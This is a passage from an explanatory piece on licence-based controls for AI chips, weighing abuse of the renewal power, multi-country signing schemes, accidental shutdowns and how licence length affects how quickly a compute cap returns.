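The power to withhold renewal could also be abused. Whoever controlled the signatures could shut down a company that criticised the government, or threaten a country during a trade dispute. Buyers abroad might choose Chinese chips over ones that Washington could disable. Requiring signatures from several countries would prevent any one of them from unlocking the chips alone, but would let each of them block everyone's renewals. If one country's signature were enough, no country could cut off its rivals, but any member could end the restriction by itself.

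Chips could also stop by mistake. If one renewal in a thousand failed each month, a company with a million chips would lose the use of about 1,000 at a time, which it could probably manage. A fault at the licensing office would be much worse, because it could stop all of them at once, including those running services for hospitals or banks. A thief with the signing key, by contrast, could license any number of chips.

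Longer licences would give engineers more time to fix a fault before chips began to stop, but they would also slow the return of the cap. If the regulator issued 90-day licences on staggered dates and then decided to end a release early, half of the chips would still have their generous licences 45 days later. The developer in the earlier example needed less time than that to train its large model.
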